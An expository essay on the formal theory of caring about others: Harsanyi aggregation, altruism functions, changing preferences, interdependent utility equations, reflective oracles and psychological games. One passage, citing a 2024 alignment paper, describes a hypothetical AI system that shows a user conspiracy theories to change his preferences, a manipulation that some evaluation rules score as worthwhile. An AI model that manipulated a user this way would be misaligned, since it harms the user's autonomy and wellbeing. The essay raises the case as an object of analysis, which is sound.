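The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under two conditions, the utility of an observer who decides on behalf of a group is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The members and the observer must all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the observer must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. If the observer also shares every preference on which the members agree, the weights can all be positive.

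Here the two members are the friend and the woman choosing only for herself. If w is her utility in that role and f is his utility, then by the theorem her overall utility has the form a·w + b·f + c, where a, b and c are constants. Each expected utility is an average weighted by probability, and if her overall utility depends only on w and f, only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves these averages.

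The theorem does not determine a and b. If she multiplies f by 3, she can divide b by 3 and make the same choices. Her decision about the evening changed only because she kept b at 1. If she already has settled preferences about what should happen to both of them, they determine the weights for any given scales. But if she is still working out how much her friend should count, the theorem doesn't help her. Harsanyi counted everyone equally, but equal weights have a definite meaning only after someone has chosen the scales.

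### Altruism without numbers

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, avoid choosing a scale by leaving out the other person's utilities. They represent an altruist as a function that takes the other person's ranking of the options and returns her own. A conformist's function returns the other person's ranking unchanged, a contrarian's reverses it, and an egocentric's returns a fixed ranking whatever the other person wants. Most of their results concern people with core preferences, which settle the choice whenever the other person is indifferent.

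They call one function more altruistic than another if the choices it leads to are always at least as good for the other person, whatever that person wants and whatever the options. An altruist is someone whose function is more altruistic than that of an egocentric with the same core preferences. They prove that someone is an altruist exactly when she satisfies the Pareto principle. This means that if her core preferences and the other person's preferences both rank one option at least as high as a second, she does too, and she strictly prefers the first if her core preferences do.

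In the holiday example, both people prefer Cairo to Delhi and Edinburgh, so an altruist must too, however their preferences are scaled. But the Pareto principle doesn't rank Athens, Berlin and Cairo, the places the three scaling methods selected, because the two people disagree about them. It is also a weak test of altruism. An egocentric passes it because she never goes against a preference that both people share. The comparative definition distinguishes degrees of altruism. For example, someone who adds up ranks becomes more altruistic as she gives the friend's ranks more weight, though the theory doesn't specify what weight to choose.

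The comparative definition also shows why the amount people give can be a misleading sign of how altruistic they are. Dziewulski and Woźny find that the more altruistic person gives more money away among altruists, but the *less* altruistic person gives more among spiteful people, because they donate only when a larger gift would hurt the recipient, perhaps through guilt.

Their theory assumes that the altruist knows the other person's ranking exactly, which is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her friend prefers Berlin and a 40 percent chance that he prefers Athens. The function gives her a ranking for each case, but to weigh the two cases she needs to know how much is at stake in each, which again requires numbers on a common scale.

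### Satisfying preferences by changing them

The woman can satisfy her friend's preferences by helping him get what he wants or by helping him change his preferences to fit what he gets. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that the second method is sometimes right. Ann, a teenager, longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix, so her parent would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her partner wants one by the sea. They can't afford both and want to go together, so they can both get what they want only if at least one of them changes their preferences.

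But Zinke also describes a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes Ann strongly want it to be even. Everybody attached to the machine has all their preferences perfectly satisfied. Most people would object to being attached, but this doesn't solve the problem, since the machine could remove their objection first. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when that is impossible. This rule fits both Ann's case and the machine, but the reasons for accepting it seem to come from autonomy, which a theory that values only the amount of satisfaction doesn't naturally include. A woman who simply cares about her friend is in a better position than the preference utilitarian,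 because expected utility theory allows her to value his present preferences for their own sake.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of judging what happens to someone whose preferences change. The paper is about AI systems that influence their users, but anyone with influence over another person faces the same choices. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently values each showing at −100, but as a believer he would value it at 100.

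Counting only Bob's initial preferences protects him, but if he were already a believer, it would keep him one even if he later began to change his mind. It also doesn't always prevent harmful influence. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Someone who counts only Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, leaving him worse off by 10 in every later period.

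If only the final preferences count, converting Bob is best even when there is just one step, because Bob approves of it once he is a believer. A compromise is to judge each moment by the preferences Bob holds then. The first showing then counts as −100 and each later one as 100, so the total is 100 after three showings and higher after more, which makes conversion worthwhile.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist considers changes that depend on which life someone chooses. In Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, one example is a person who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He also gives a case in which two natural principles contradict each other. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, and negative numbers that she is against it:

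| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, so life 1 seems better for her. But she would favour life 2 while leading it and be neutral about life 1 while leading that, so life 2 is good for her and life 1 is not. Bykvist gives up the principle that a life is better for her if she would prefer it whichever life she led. On his view, only her attitude to each life while leading it matters. That attitude is 0 for life 1 and 6 for life 2, so life 2 is better for her.

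This rule gives the sensible answer that Derek should not become a poet. In Bykvist's table the signs alone decide which life is better, but if the woman in it would favour both lives, we would have to compare how strongly two possible versions of her favour them, which is the problem of scale again, within one person. His rule also seems to imply that the preference adjustment machine is good, since everyone attached to it favours the life they are leading. Bykvist can exclude the machine by counting only rational and autonomous preferences, but that restriction relies on the value that Zinke thought preference utilitarianism could not explain.

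A person's present wishes can also concern a future in which they no longer hold them. Bykvist wants to be honest later in life even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares about honesty. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that someone deciding whether to become a parent acts for a collective of past, present and future selves. Her present self may count for somewhat more, but her future selves have a claim because they must live with the result, and perhaps her past selves do too because of the sacrifices they made. The woman could treat her friend the same way, but she would then need a weight for each of his selves as well as a scale for comparing them.

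Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that uses no weights. A way of acting is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This is the Pareto principle applied to one person's possible selves, and it can permit influence that all of them would welcome. But in Bob's case it permits only inaction, and the same may happen whenever the possible selves disagree sharply. The rule also requires a definite answer to what would have happened without the influence, which is hard to give for a computer system and harder for a friend of twenty years.

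## Agents whose utilities depend on each other

If the friend also cares how well things go for the woman, each person's utility depends on the other's, so we have to solve for both at once. A solution is a fixed point, meaning that if we put the two utilities into the equations, we get the same utilities back.

### Two people

Let x₁ be what an outcome is worth to the woman apart from her friend's happiness, and x₂ what it is worth to him apart from hers. These are their direct benefits. Let a be the weight she gives to his utility and b the weight he gives to hers. In the simplest model:

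u₁ = x₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = x₂ + b·u₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ + ab·u₁. If ab is not 1, the solution is:

u₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂) / (1 − ab)

u₂ = (x₂ + b·x₁) / (1 − ab)

Suppose the woman wins a prize worth 3 to her and nothing happens to her friend, so x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. If a = b = 0.5, her utility is 3/0.75 = 4 and his is 1.5/0.75 = 2. His pleasure for her adds 1 to the 3 she gets from the prize. If they dislike each other and a = b = −0.5, his utility is −2, but hers is still 4 because his annoyance adds as much to it as his pleasure did.

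The sizes of a and b depend on the scales we choose for the two people's utilities, but the product ab doesn't. If we double all his utilities, a halves and b doubles. The solutions are also weighted sums of x₁ and x₂, so expected utilities obey the same equations.

Some decision analysts think the woman should count only x₂, her friend's direct benefit. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) discusses Bell and Keeney's argument that counting his whole utility leads to double counting and endless comparisons. Simon and colleagues reply that the comparisons can usually be resolved, and that his whole utility, which includes any happiness he gets from her prize, better represents what she cares about.

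In the linear case with two people, this dispute makes no difference to her choices. Her utility is (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − ab), and dividing by the positive constant 1 − ab leaves her preferences unchanged. The dispute does matter when there is a third person. Suppose she gives her friend's utility a weight of 0.5, and he gives his sister's utility a weight of 0.5. The sister's direct benefit then has a weight of 0.25 in the woman's utility, even if the two women have never met. If the woman counted only her friend's direct benefit, his sister's benefit would have no weight.

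### How the equations can fail

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects three examples of what can go wrong when utilities depend on each other. In one, each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, so u₁ = 1 + u₂ = 2 + u₁, which is impossible. If we write the utilities as u₁ = x₁ + au₂ and u₂ = x₂ + bu₁, this example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ab = 1. When two people each want only what the other wants, ab is also 1, but x₁ and x₂ are both 0, so any number is a solution as long as the two utilities are equal.

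In another example, which Ray and Vohra take from Vásquez and Weretka, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both equations hold if the utilities are both 0 or both 1. Two people who love each other could therefore be happy or unhappy in the same circumstances, so the outcome doesn't determine either person's utility.

We could choose the happy solution because it is stable. If both utilities start at 0.0001, taking square roots repeatedly gives 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and so on towards 1. But other curves have several stable solutions. In those cases we could include the couple's mood in the description of the outcome, but the couple would need a way to estimate how likely each mood is before choosing between lotteries.

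The last example has only one solution, but it is absurd. If each person gives the other's utility a weight of 2, ab is 4 and u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3. Suppose a dinner is worth 1 to each of them. Each gets a utility of −1 if they have it and 0 if they cancel it, so two people who enjoy the dinner and care about each other would prefer to cancel it.

The economist David Pearce pointed out that no plausible process leads to this solution. If the woman's direct benefit falls by 1, her utility first falls by 1. Her friend's then falls by 2, which lowers the woman's by another 4, and the losses keep growing. Yet the formula implies that both their utilities rise, a problem Pearce called instability.

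### Larger groups and later generations

For a group of n people, let u be the list of their utilities and x the list of their direct benefits. Let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's utility, with zeros on the diagonal. The equations and their solution are:

u = x + Ju

u = (I − J)⁻¹x

I is the identity matrix, and the solution requires I − J to have an inverse. We can also substitute the first equation into itself repeatedly:

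u = x + Jx + J²x + J³x + ...

The term Jx is what people gain from each other's direct benefits, J²x is what they gain from those gains, and so on. With the woman's prize and a = b = 0.5, adding one term at a time gives (3, 0), (3, 1.5), (3.75, 1.5) and (3.75, 1.875). These sums approach (4, 2).

The series converges for every x exactly when all the eigenvalues of J have absolute value below 1. Eigenvalues measure how much repeated multiplication by J stretches or shrinks a list of numbers. For two people, the condition is that ab lies between −1 and 1. One weight can therefore be large if the other is small enough. For example, the woman could give her friend's utility a weight of 3 if he gives hers a weight between −1/3 and 1/3.

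A group can fail this condition even if every pair in it would pass. Suppose three siblings each give each of the others a weight of 0.6. Any two of them alone would pass, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 1. But if an outcome is worth 1 to each of the three, each sibling's utility u satisfies u = 1 + 1.2u, so u = −5. Weights of 0.4 would give a sensible u = 5, and weights of 0.5 would give no solution.

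Pearce's condition for people who wish each other well rules out the siblings' weights of 0.6. It is a form of the Hawkins–Simon condition, which economists also use for industries that consume each other's products. The determinants of I − J for the first person, the first two, and so on up to the whole group must all be positive. The determinant is 0.64 for two siblings but −0.512 for all three. When no weight is negative, the condition holds exactly when the series converges. It also ensures that a direct benefit to one person never lowers anyone's utility.

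*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. I − J has a dominant diagonal if we can rescale people's utilities so that the weights each person gives to the others, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. Suppose the woman gives her friend a weight of 3 and he gives her a weight of 0.25. If we multiply his utilities by 3.5, the weights become about 0.86 and 0.875, so the condition holds. Nobody has to decide which scales are right, because the condition requires only that some choice of scales works.

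Bergstrom extends this theory to infinitely many people, such as an endless series of generations. Suppose each generation gives the next one's utility a weight of 0.5:

uₜ = xₜ + 0.5·uₜ₊₁

Repeated substitution gives generation t a utility of xₜ + 0.5·xₜ₊₁ + 0.25·xₜ₊₂ + …, so the weight on descendants' direct benefits halves with each generation. If every direct benefit is 1, every generation has a utility of 2.

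Unlike a finite system, this one has other solutions. We can add 1 to the first generation's utility, 2 to the second's, 4 to the third's and so on, and every equation will still hold. Each generation is happier because the next will be happier still, although none receives any extra direct benefit. To exclude such solutions, we have to require that utilities stay within some limit.

Generations can also care about their parents. Suppose the series of generations has no beginning or end, and each generation gives its parents and its children a weight of 0.4 each. In the bounded solution, a direct benefit to the children then counts half as much as a direct benefit to oneself, and a direct benefit to the grandchildren counts a quarter as much. The same fractions apply to parents and grandparents. The fraction for children is more than 0.4 because a benefit to them also pleases the grandchildren,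 which pleases the children further.

### When every equilibrium is Pareto optimal

The direct benefits so far have been fixed, but people can usually affect them. Ray and Vohra study games in which each player's utility depends on her own action and on the other players' utilities. The others' actions affect her utility only by affecting theirs.

The equations must be coherent, which means that they have exactly one solution for every combination of actions and that utilities cannot explode. To rule out explosion, whenever the largest absolute value in a list of utilities is big enough, putting that list into the equations must give a list whose largest absolute value is smaller. The equations must also be coherent for any subgroup of players when we hold everyone else's utility fixed, and each player's utility must vary continuously with the others' utilities. A game that meets all these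 conditions is called a "game of love and hate".

A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only her own action. It is Pareto optimal if no other combination would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium of a game of love and hate is Pareto optimal, whether the players love each other, hate each other or have mixed feelings.

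The linear case with two people helps explain this surprising result. The woman's action affects only x₁, and her friend's affects only x₂. She can make him happier only by being happier herself, so she chooses the action with the highest x₁, and he chooses the one with the highest x₂. This is the best possible outcome for both if they love each other, but if they hate each other, each would like the other to choose something worse. A pact to both choose worse actions for themselves could leave both better off only if ab were greater than 1.

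The proof begins with Ray and Vohra's lemma that a change of action is profitable exactly when it would look profitable to a naive player, who assumes that her action won't affect anyone else's utility.

Suppose two identical players each get 2 in equilibrium but would each get 3 if both chose a different action. Let g(u) be what a player gets from that other action when her opponent's utility is u. Since both get 3 when both choose it, g(3) = 3. Neither player gains by switching to it alone, so by the lemma g(2) is at most 2. For very low u, g(u) must be greater than u because utilities cannot explode. Since g is continuous, g(u) must therefore equal u at some u no greater than 2. The equations then have a solution other than 3, which contradicts coherence.

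With three or more players, the whole group may not have a second solution, so the proof removes players step by step, holding their utilities fixed, until it reaches a contradiction. These steps require subgroups to be coherent too. Ray and Vohra construct a three-player game that satisfies every condition except subgroup coherence and has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another outcome.

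The prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the twins' game of nice and nasty, seems to contradict the theorem. In Ray and Vohra's example, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. In equilibrium both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

We can write the same prisoner's dilemma in terms of how happy the other player is, even though players seem to care only about what the other does. If v is the other player's utility, a cooperator gets 9 − 2v and a defector gets 6 − 2v. For each combination of actions, these equations have one solution, which gives exactly the payoffs above.

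But the equations are not coherent, because the two weights of −2 multiply to 4, so utilities can grow without bound. This is the same instability as in the dinner example, with hatred in place of love. Starting from mutual defection, a naive player would expect cooperation to raise her utility from 2 to 9 − 2 × 2 = 5. But her opponent's utility rises to 4, so she ends up with 9 − 2 × 4 = 1.

If we change these functions so that utilities cannot explode but keep them continuous, some combination of actions must have more than one solution. Ray and Vohra give a discontinuous version that prevents explosions and keeps the solutions unique. They also show that, under a mild condition, any game with continuous payoffs can be written with continuous functions of the other players' utilities. If such a game has an equilibrium that isn't Pareto optimal, those functions must fail to be coherent for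 the whole group or for a subgroup. The theorem therefore applies only to a special kind of game, and Ray and Vohra don't claim that such games are common.

### Stronger feelings and scarce spaghetti

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a much shorter proof. It requires smooth utility functions and replaces coherence with a condition on how strongly utilities respond to each other. For two people in the linear case, the condition is that ab is less than 1. In general, I − J must have a positive determinant for the whole group and for every subgroup. Then, however we disturb people's utilities, at least one person's own equation pulls that person's utility back.

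Their result covers some cases that Ray and Vohra's theorem excludes. If the woman gives her friend a weight of 3, a large rise in his utility causes an even larger rise in hers, which violates Ray and Vohra's ban on explosions. But the new condition holds if he gives her a weight of 0.25, because 3 × 0.25 is less than 1.

The condition also allows ab to be below −1. Suppose she gives him a weight of 2 and he gives her a weight of −1. With her prize of 3, the only solution is u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, and each person's utility rises with their own direct benefit. But repeated substitution gives (3, 0), (3, −3), (−3, −3), (−3, 3), (9, 3) and then ever larger swings. Heifetz and colleagues consider it plausible to require convergence as well, since otherwise a small mistake about another person's happiness would grow with each reassessment.

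Earlier economists, including Pearce, had found that mutual affection could lead to outcomes that weren't Pareto optimal. Heifetz and colleagues explain that in those models people's actions affect each other directly. For example, whatever one person eats is no longer available to the other.

An example adapted from Bergstrom illustrates the problem. Romeo and Juliet each start with one portion of spaghetti, and each person's direct benefit is the square root of the amount they eat. Romeo gives Juliet's utility a weight of a = 2, and she gives his a weight of b = 1/4, so ab = 0.5. They can trade at market prices, but each buys only for themselves.

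In equilibrium they eat one portion each, which gives Romeo a utility of 6 and Juliet 2.5. If Romeo ate about 0.3 portions and Juliet 1.7, their utilities would be about 6.3 and 2.9. Both would prefer this, but the market doesn't let Romeo give spaghetti away. The theorem therefore applies to the woman and her friend only if each affects the other solely by being happy or unhappy, which is unusual among friends.

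### Programs that call each other

Suppose the woman and her friend each write a program to calculate their own utility. Her program runs his to find u₂, multiplies the result by a and adds x₁. His program runs hers in the same way. Her program starts his, which starts a new copy of hers, and so on. Neither program ever halts, even with a = b = 0.5, where the equations are easy to solve.

If repeated substitution converges, the program can start with a guess and keep updating it. With ab = 0.25, the error shrinks by a factor of four every two rounds, so ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. The program can calculate how many rounds it needs for any desired precision, so the utilities are computable. With a = 2 and b = −1, full updates make the values swing more and more widely, but the program can solve the equations directly or move only a third of the way towards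 each new value, which converges.

Neither method solves the problem when the programs must also predict each other's choices. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is an ordinary program that can predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would always have chosen differently.

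More computing power doesn't help. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. Even an oracle that could determine whether any ordinary program halts could not always predict programs that also consult it.

A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does this program return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

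The random answers prevent paradoxes. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly at that threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle answers every such question consistently.

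An agent whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 can use this oracle to choose between two actions. If the actions have expected utilities U₀ and U₁, the agent constructs a program that returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when the second action is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes the second action if the answer is yes.

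In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let q be the probability that the second player chooses heads. The first player's expected utility is q for heads and 1 − q for tails. The formula gives (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q, so the first player chooses heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse, so the choices are consistent only if both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it.

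But reflective oracles don't remove every ambiguity. Suppose the woman's program returns 1 if the oracle indicates that her friend's program will probably return 1, and his does the same with hers. The programs could both always return 1, both always return 0, or both return 1 half the time. All three results are consistent, and which one occurs depends on the oracle. These oracles also don't help when each utility is 1 plus the other's, because no numbers between 0 and 1 satisfy those equations.

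A program can find the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions if the programs in those questions consult the oracle only about other questions in the set, and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into an ordinary game, and any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of the game gives consistent answers. For the full set of questions, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a proof that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that approach the right answers but may never be able to tell how close they are.

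*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies these oracles to players who don't know each other's strategies. To learn about an opponent, a player must start by giving some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the opponent really uses. This is difficult when the opponent is learning too, because the set of possible strategies must include ones for reasoning about all the others. Reflective oracles make it possible to define such a set. The set includes limit-computable strategies that come as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium, even if the players don't know which game they are playing.

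## Preferences about beliefs, intentions and desires

People also care about each other's beliefs, intentions and desires. A woman buying her friend a birthday present may want to surprise him, and whether she succeeds depends on what he expects. She may want to repay his kindness, and whether he was kind depends on what he meant to do for her. Or she may want to be wanted, which depends on his desires.

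### Surprise

Suppose she is choosing between a book and a scarf, and her payoff is one minus the probability that her friend assigned to the present he receives. If q is his probability for the book, the book is worth 1 − q to her and the scarf is worth q. If she is sure to give the book and he knows it, q is 1, so she would do better with the scarf. If she gives the book 70 percent of the time and he knows that, the scarf is worth 0.7 and the book 0.3, so she would again do better with the scarf. Only an even mixture is stable, because both presents are then worth 1/2 and she has no reason to change.

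John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to represent preferences like hers. In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) explains that in a psychological game, utility can also depend on the player's beliefs about what others will do, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on without end. The woman can't observe q, so she has to use her estimate of it, which is a belief about a belief.

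Wanting to meet expectations has the opposite effect from wanting to confound them. It can produce many solutions, as some of the equations for interdependent utilities do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a taxi passenger whose utility is the money she has left minus twice the amount by which her tip falls short of what she thinks the driver expects. If she thinks he expects 3 dollars, tipping 2 saves her 1 dollar but guilt lowers her utility by 2, so she tips 3. If she thinks he expects 5, she tips 5. Any tip she can afford is therefore stable if both of them expect it.

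The woman's preference for surprise seems to violate the independence axiom. Suppose her friend always knows the probability p with which she will give the book. Her expected payoff is then p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if she is certain which present she will give, and 1/2 for an even mixture. Under independence, someone indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. But she prefers a mixture, because mixing changes her friend's expectations and therefore what each present is worth to her.

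If the outcomes include his expectations, she can rank lotteries over them without violating any axiom. For example, "he gets the book after giving it a probability of 0.5" has utility 0.5, and "he gets the book after being certain of the scarf" has utility 1. But she can't work out what each present is worth until she knows what he expects, which depends on what she is likely to do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg contrast this with games in which players are unsure of each other's abilities or tastes, where beliefs about abilities are inputs to the analysis. In a psychological game, the relevant beliefs are about the players' own choices, so we have to work out the choices and the payoffs together.

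The woman can carry out her even mixture because, once the coin has landed, she doesn't mind which present she gives. But Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, argues that an executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner can't do so, because he can't commit in advance to a random schedule.

We can see why by giving the executioner the same kind of payoff as the woman. Suppose he must hang the prisoner on a day from Monday to Friday, and his payoff is one minus the probability the prisoner assigned that morning to being hanged that day. By Friday the prisoner is certain, so waiting until then is worth 0. On Thursday the executioner would therefore rather act than wait, unless the prisoner is already certain. The prisoner can work this out, so he is certain on Thursday too. The same reasoning applies to Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday, so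 the executioner hangs him on Monday, when he expects it, and gets 0. If the executioner could commit to a day drawn at random, he would get about 0.54 on average.

### Beliefs that change during the game

In the 1989 theory, the only beliefs that can affect a player's utility are her own beliefs from before the game starts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extend the theory so that utility can also depend on beliefs that players revise during the game, on other players' beliefs and on plans.

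One of their examples is about guilt. An investor can keep her money, which is worth 1 to her, or trust a partner with it. If she trusts him, he can share the proceeds, so that each gets 2, or take 4 for himself and leave her with nothing. Let β be his estimate of the probability she assigned to his sharing. Taking everything is worth 4 − 5β to him, since he feels guiltier the more he thinks she expected him to share.

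If she trusts him and is rational, she must think there is at least a 1/2 chance that he will share, because otherwise she would have kept her money. He can work this out, so β is at least 1/2. Grabbing is then worth at most 1.5 to him, so he shares. She can foresee this, so she trusts him. The argument depends on what he learns from being trusted, so a theory restricted to initial beliefs can't reproduce it.

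### Repaying kindness

Whether an act is kind also depends on beliefs. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes a measure of kindness that Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger developed from Matthew Rabin's work. My kindness to you is the amount I expect you to get, minus the average of the least and the most I could have expected you to get if I had acted differently.

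For example, suppose the woman can leave her friend with 5, or let him decide how to divide 10 between them. If he decides, he can take 9 and leave her 1, or give her 9 and keep 1. Let p be the probability she gives to his taking 9. If she lets him decide, she expects him to get 1 + 8p. Her kindness is this amount minus the average of it and 5, which comes to 4p − 2. His kindness to her is −4 if he takes and 4 if he gives. If he cares about reciprocity, his utility is his own payoff plus some positive number times the product of the two kindnesses. With that number set at 1, his options are worth:

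| Her probability that he takes | Taking | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | −7 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

If she was sure he would take the money, letting him decide was generous, and he wants to give it to her. If she was sure he would give it to her, she let him decide in order to get 9 for herself at his expense, and he wants to take it. He therefore would not want to carry out any definite plan that she predicted correctly. The only stable case is that he takes the money with probability 3/4 and she expects this.

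This measure needs a restriction, because options that nobody would use can distort it, as they distort range scaling. Suppose a proposer can split 10 evenly, or keep 9 and offer 1. An offer of 1 that the other person will accept has a kindness of 1 − (1 + 5)/2 = −2. If the proposer could also set off a bomb that leaves each of them with −100, the least the proposer could have given falls to −100, the average of the least and the most falls to −47.5, and the kindness of the same offer rises to 48.5. Rabin, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, avoid this by ignoring options that hurt both people, though they differ over the details.

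### A weight that depends on behaviour

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, derive reciprocity from axioms, without using beliefs about beliefs. Each player has a selfish utility, which measures only what she gets for herself. She also has preferences among her own strategies, which may depend on her opponent's strategy. For any fixed strategy of the opponent, these preferences must satisfy continuity and independence. If two of her strategies give her opponent the same selfish utility, she must prefer the one that gives her more. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that she ranks her strategies by the expected value of

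u₁ + a·u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the selfish utilities of the player and her opponent. The weight a can be positive or negative, and it depends on what the opponent does.

Segal and Sobel also assume that each player ranks her opponent's strategies by how nice they are. She could, for example, rank them by the highest selfish utility that each allows her to reach. Their further axioms imply that *a* is larger for the nicer of two strategies if niceness moves in only one direction as probability shifts from one to the other.

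In Ray and Vohra's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose a player gives her opponent's payoff a weight of 1 if he cooperates and −0.5 if he defects. When he cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to her and defecting 4 + 1 = 5. When he defects, cooperating is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and defecting 2 − 1 = 1. If both players have these weights, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Under Segal and Sobel's continuity and independence axioms, every game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

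But this representation can't distinguish two intentions behind the same act. Rabin gives the example of a couple in which one person prefers opera and the other boxing. Each gets 1 if they meet at their own favourite, 1/2 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. If he goes to the boxing expecting her to join him, he is being kind, since going to the opera would leave her alone, so she wants to join him. If he goes to the boxing expecting her at the opera, he is depriving her of his company, and she may want to stay at the opera to deprive him of hers. A weight that depends only on his strategy can't produce both preferences, because his strategy is the same in both cases. Battigalli and Dufwenberg mention a version of Segal and Sobel's approach in which preferences depend on everything the players are expected to do. This dependence makes it a reformulation of psychological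 games.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer let preferences depend on what kind of person the other player is. This risks a circular definition. If a reciprocator is someone who is generous to reciprocators, we can't identify one until we have identified the others. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this by defining a person's type as a series of descriptions. The first covers only which preferences she might have. The second covers how her preferences depend on other people's first descriptions, and so on.

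For instance, the first stage might sort people into those who are always selfish, always generous, or sometimes selfish and sometimes generous. The second stage could then describe a reciprocator as someone in the last group who is generous to everyone except the always selfish. Two reciprocators will therefore be generous to each other, and the description isn't circular.

Other descriptions fail this test. In a population of two clans, each generous to its own members and selfish to the other's, everyone is sometimes generous and sometimes selfish, so the first stage gives them all the same description. With no differences to start from, later stages cannot distinguish the clans unless the clans also differ in some other way, such as the colour of their coats.

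### Utility on descriptions

The woman's payoff varied smoothly with her friend's probability for each present, but people often think more coarsely, either expecting a present or not. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, represent this by assigning utility to situations. A situation is a complete, consistent set of statements in a chosen language, with statements like "Bob proposes" and "Alice is certain that Bob will propose". Players can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference.

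This approach makes the choice of language explicit and describes worlds in the agent's own concepts, as the defender of reductive utility suggested for the painter. It also applies to shopping. A buyer may drive five kilometres to save 50 dollars on a 300-dollar purchase but not on a 20,000-dollar car, perhaps because her language for large prices doesn't distinguish 20,000 from 20,050.

Coarse beliefs can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose Bob wants to propose to Alice only if it will surprise her. He gets 1 if he proposes when she isn't certain that he will, or if he holds back when she is certain, and 0 otherwise. An even mixture no longer works, because if Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a proposal, she isn't certain, and proposing is worth 1 to Bob while holding back is worth 0. So he will propose for sure, but once she knows this, he would rather hold back.

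Bjorndahl and colleagues prove a similar result for a game they call indignant altruism. It is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change reflects the players' reluctance to defect when they are expected to. If Bob is certain that Alice will defect, defecting is worth −1 to her, whatever he does. The same applies to Bob if Alice is certain that he will defect.

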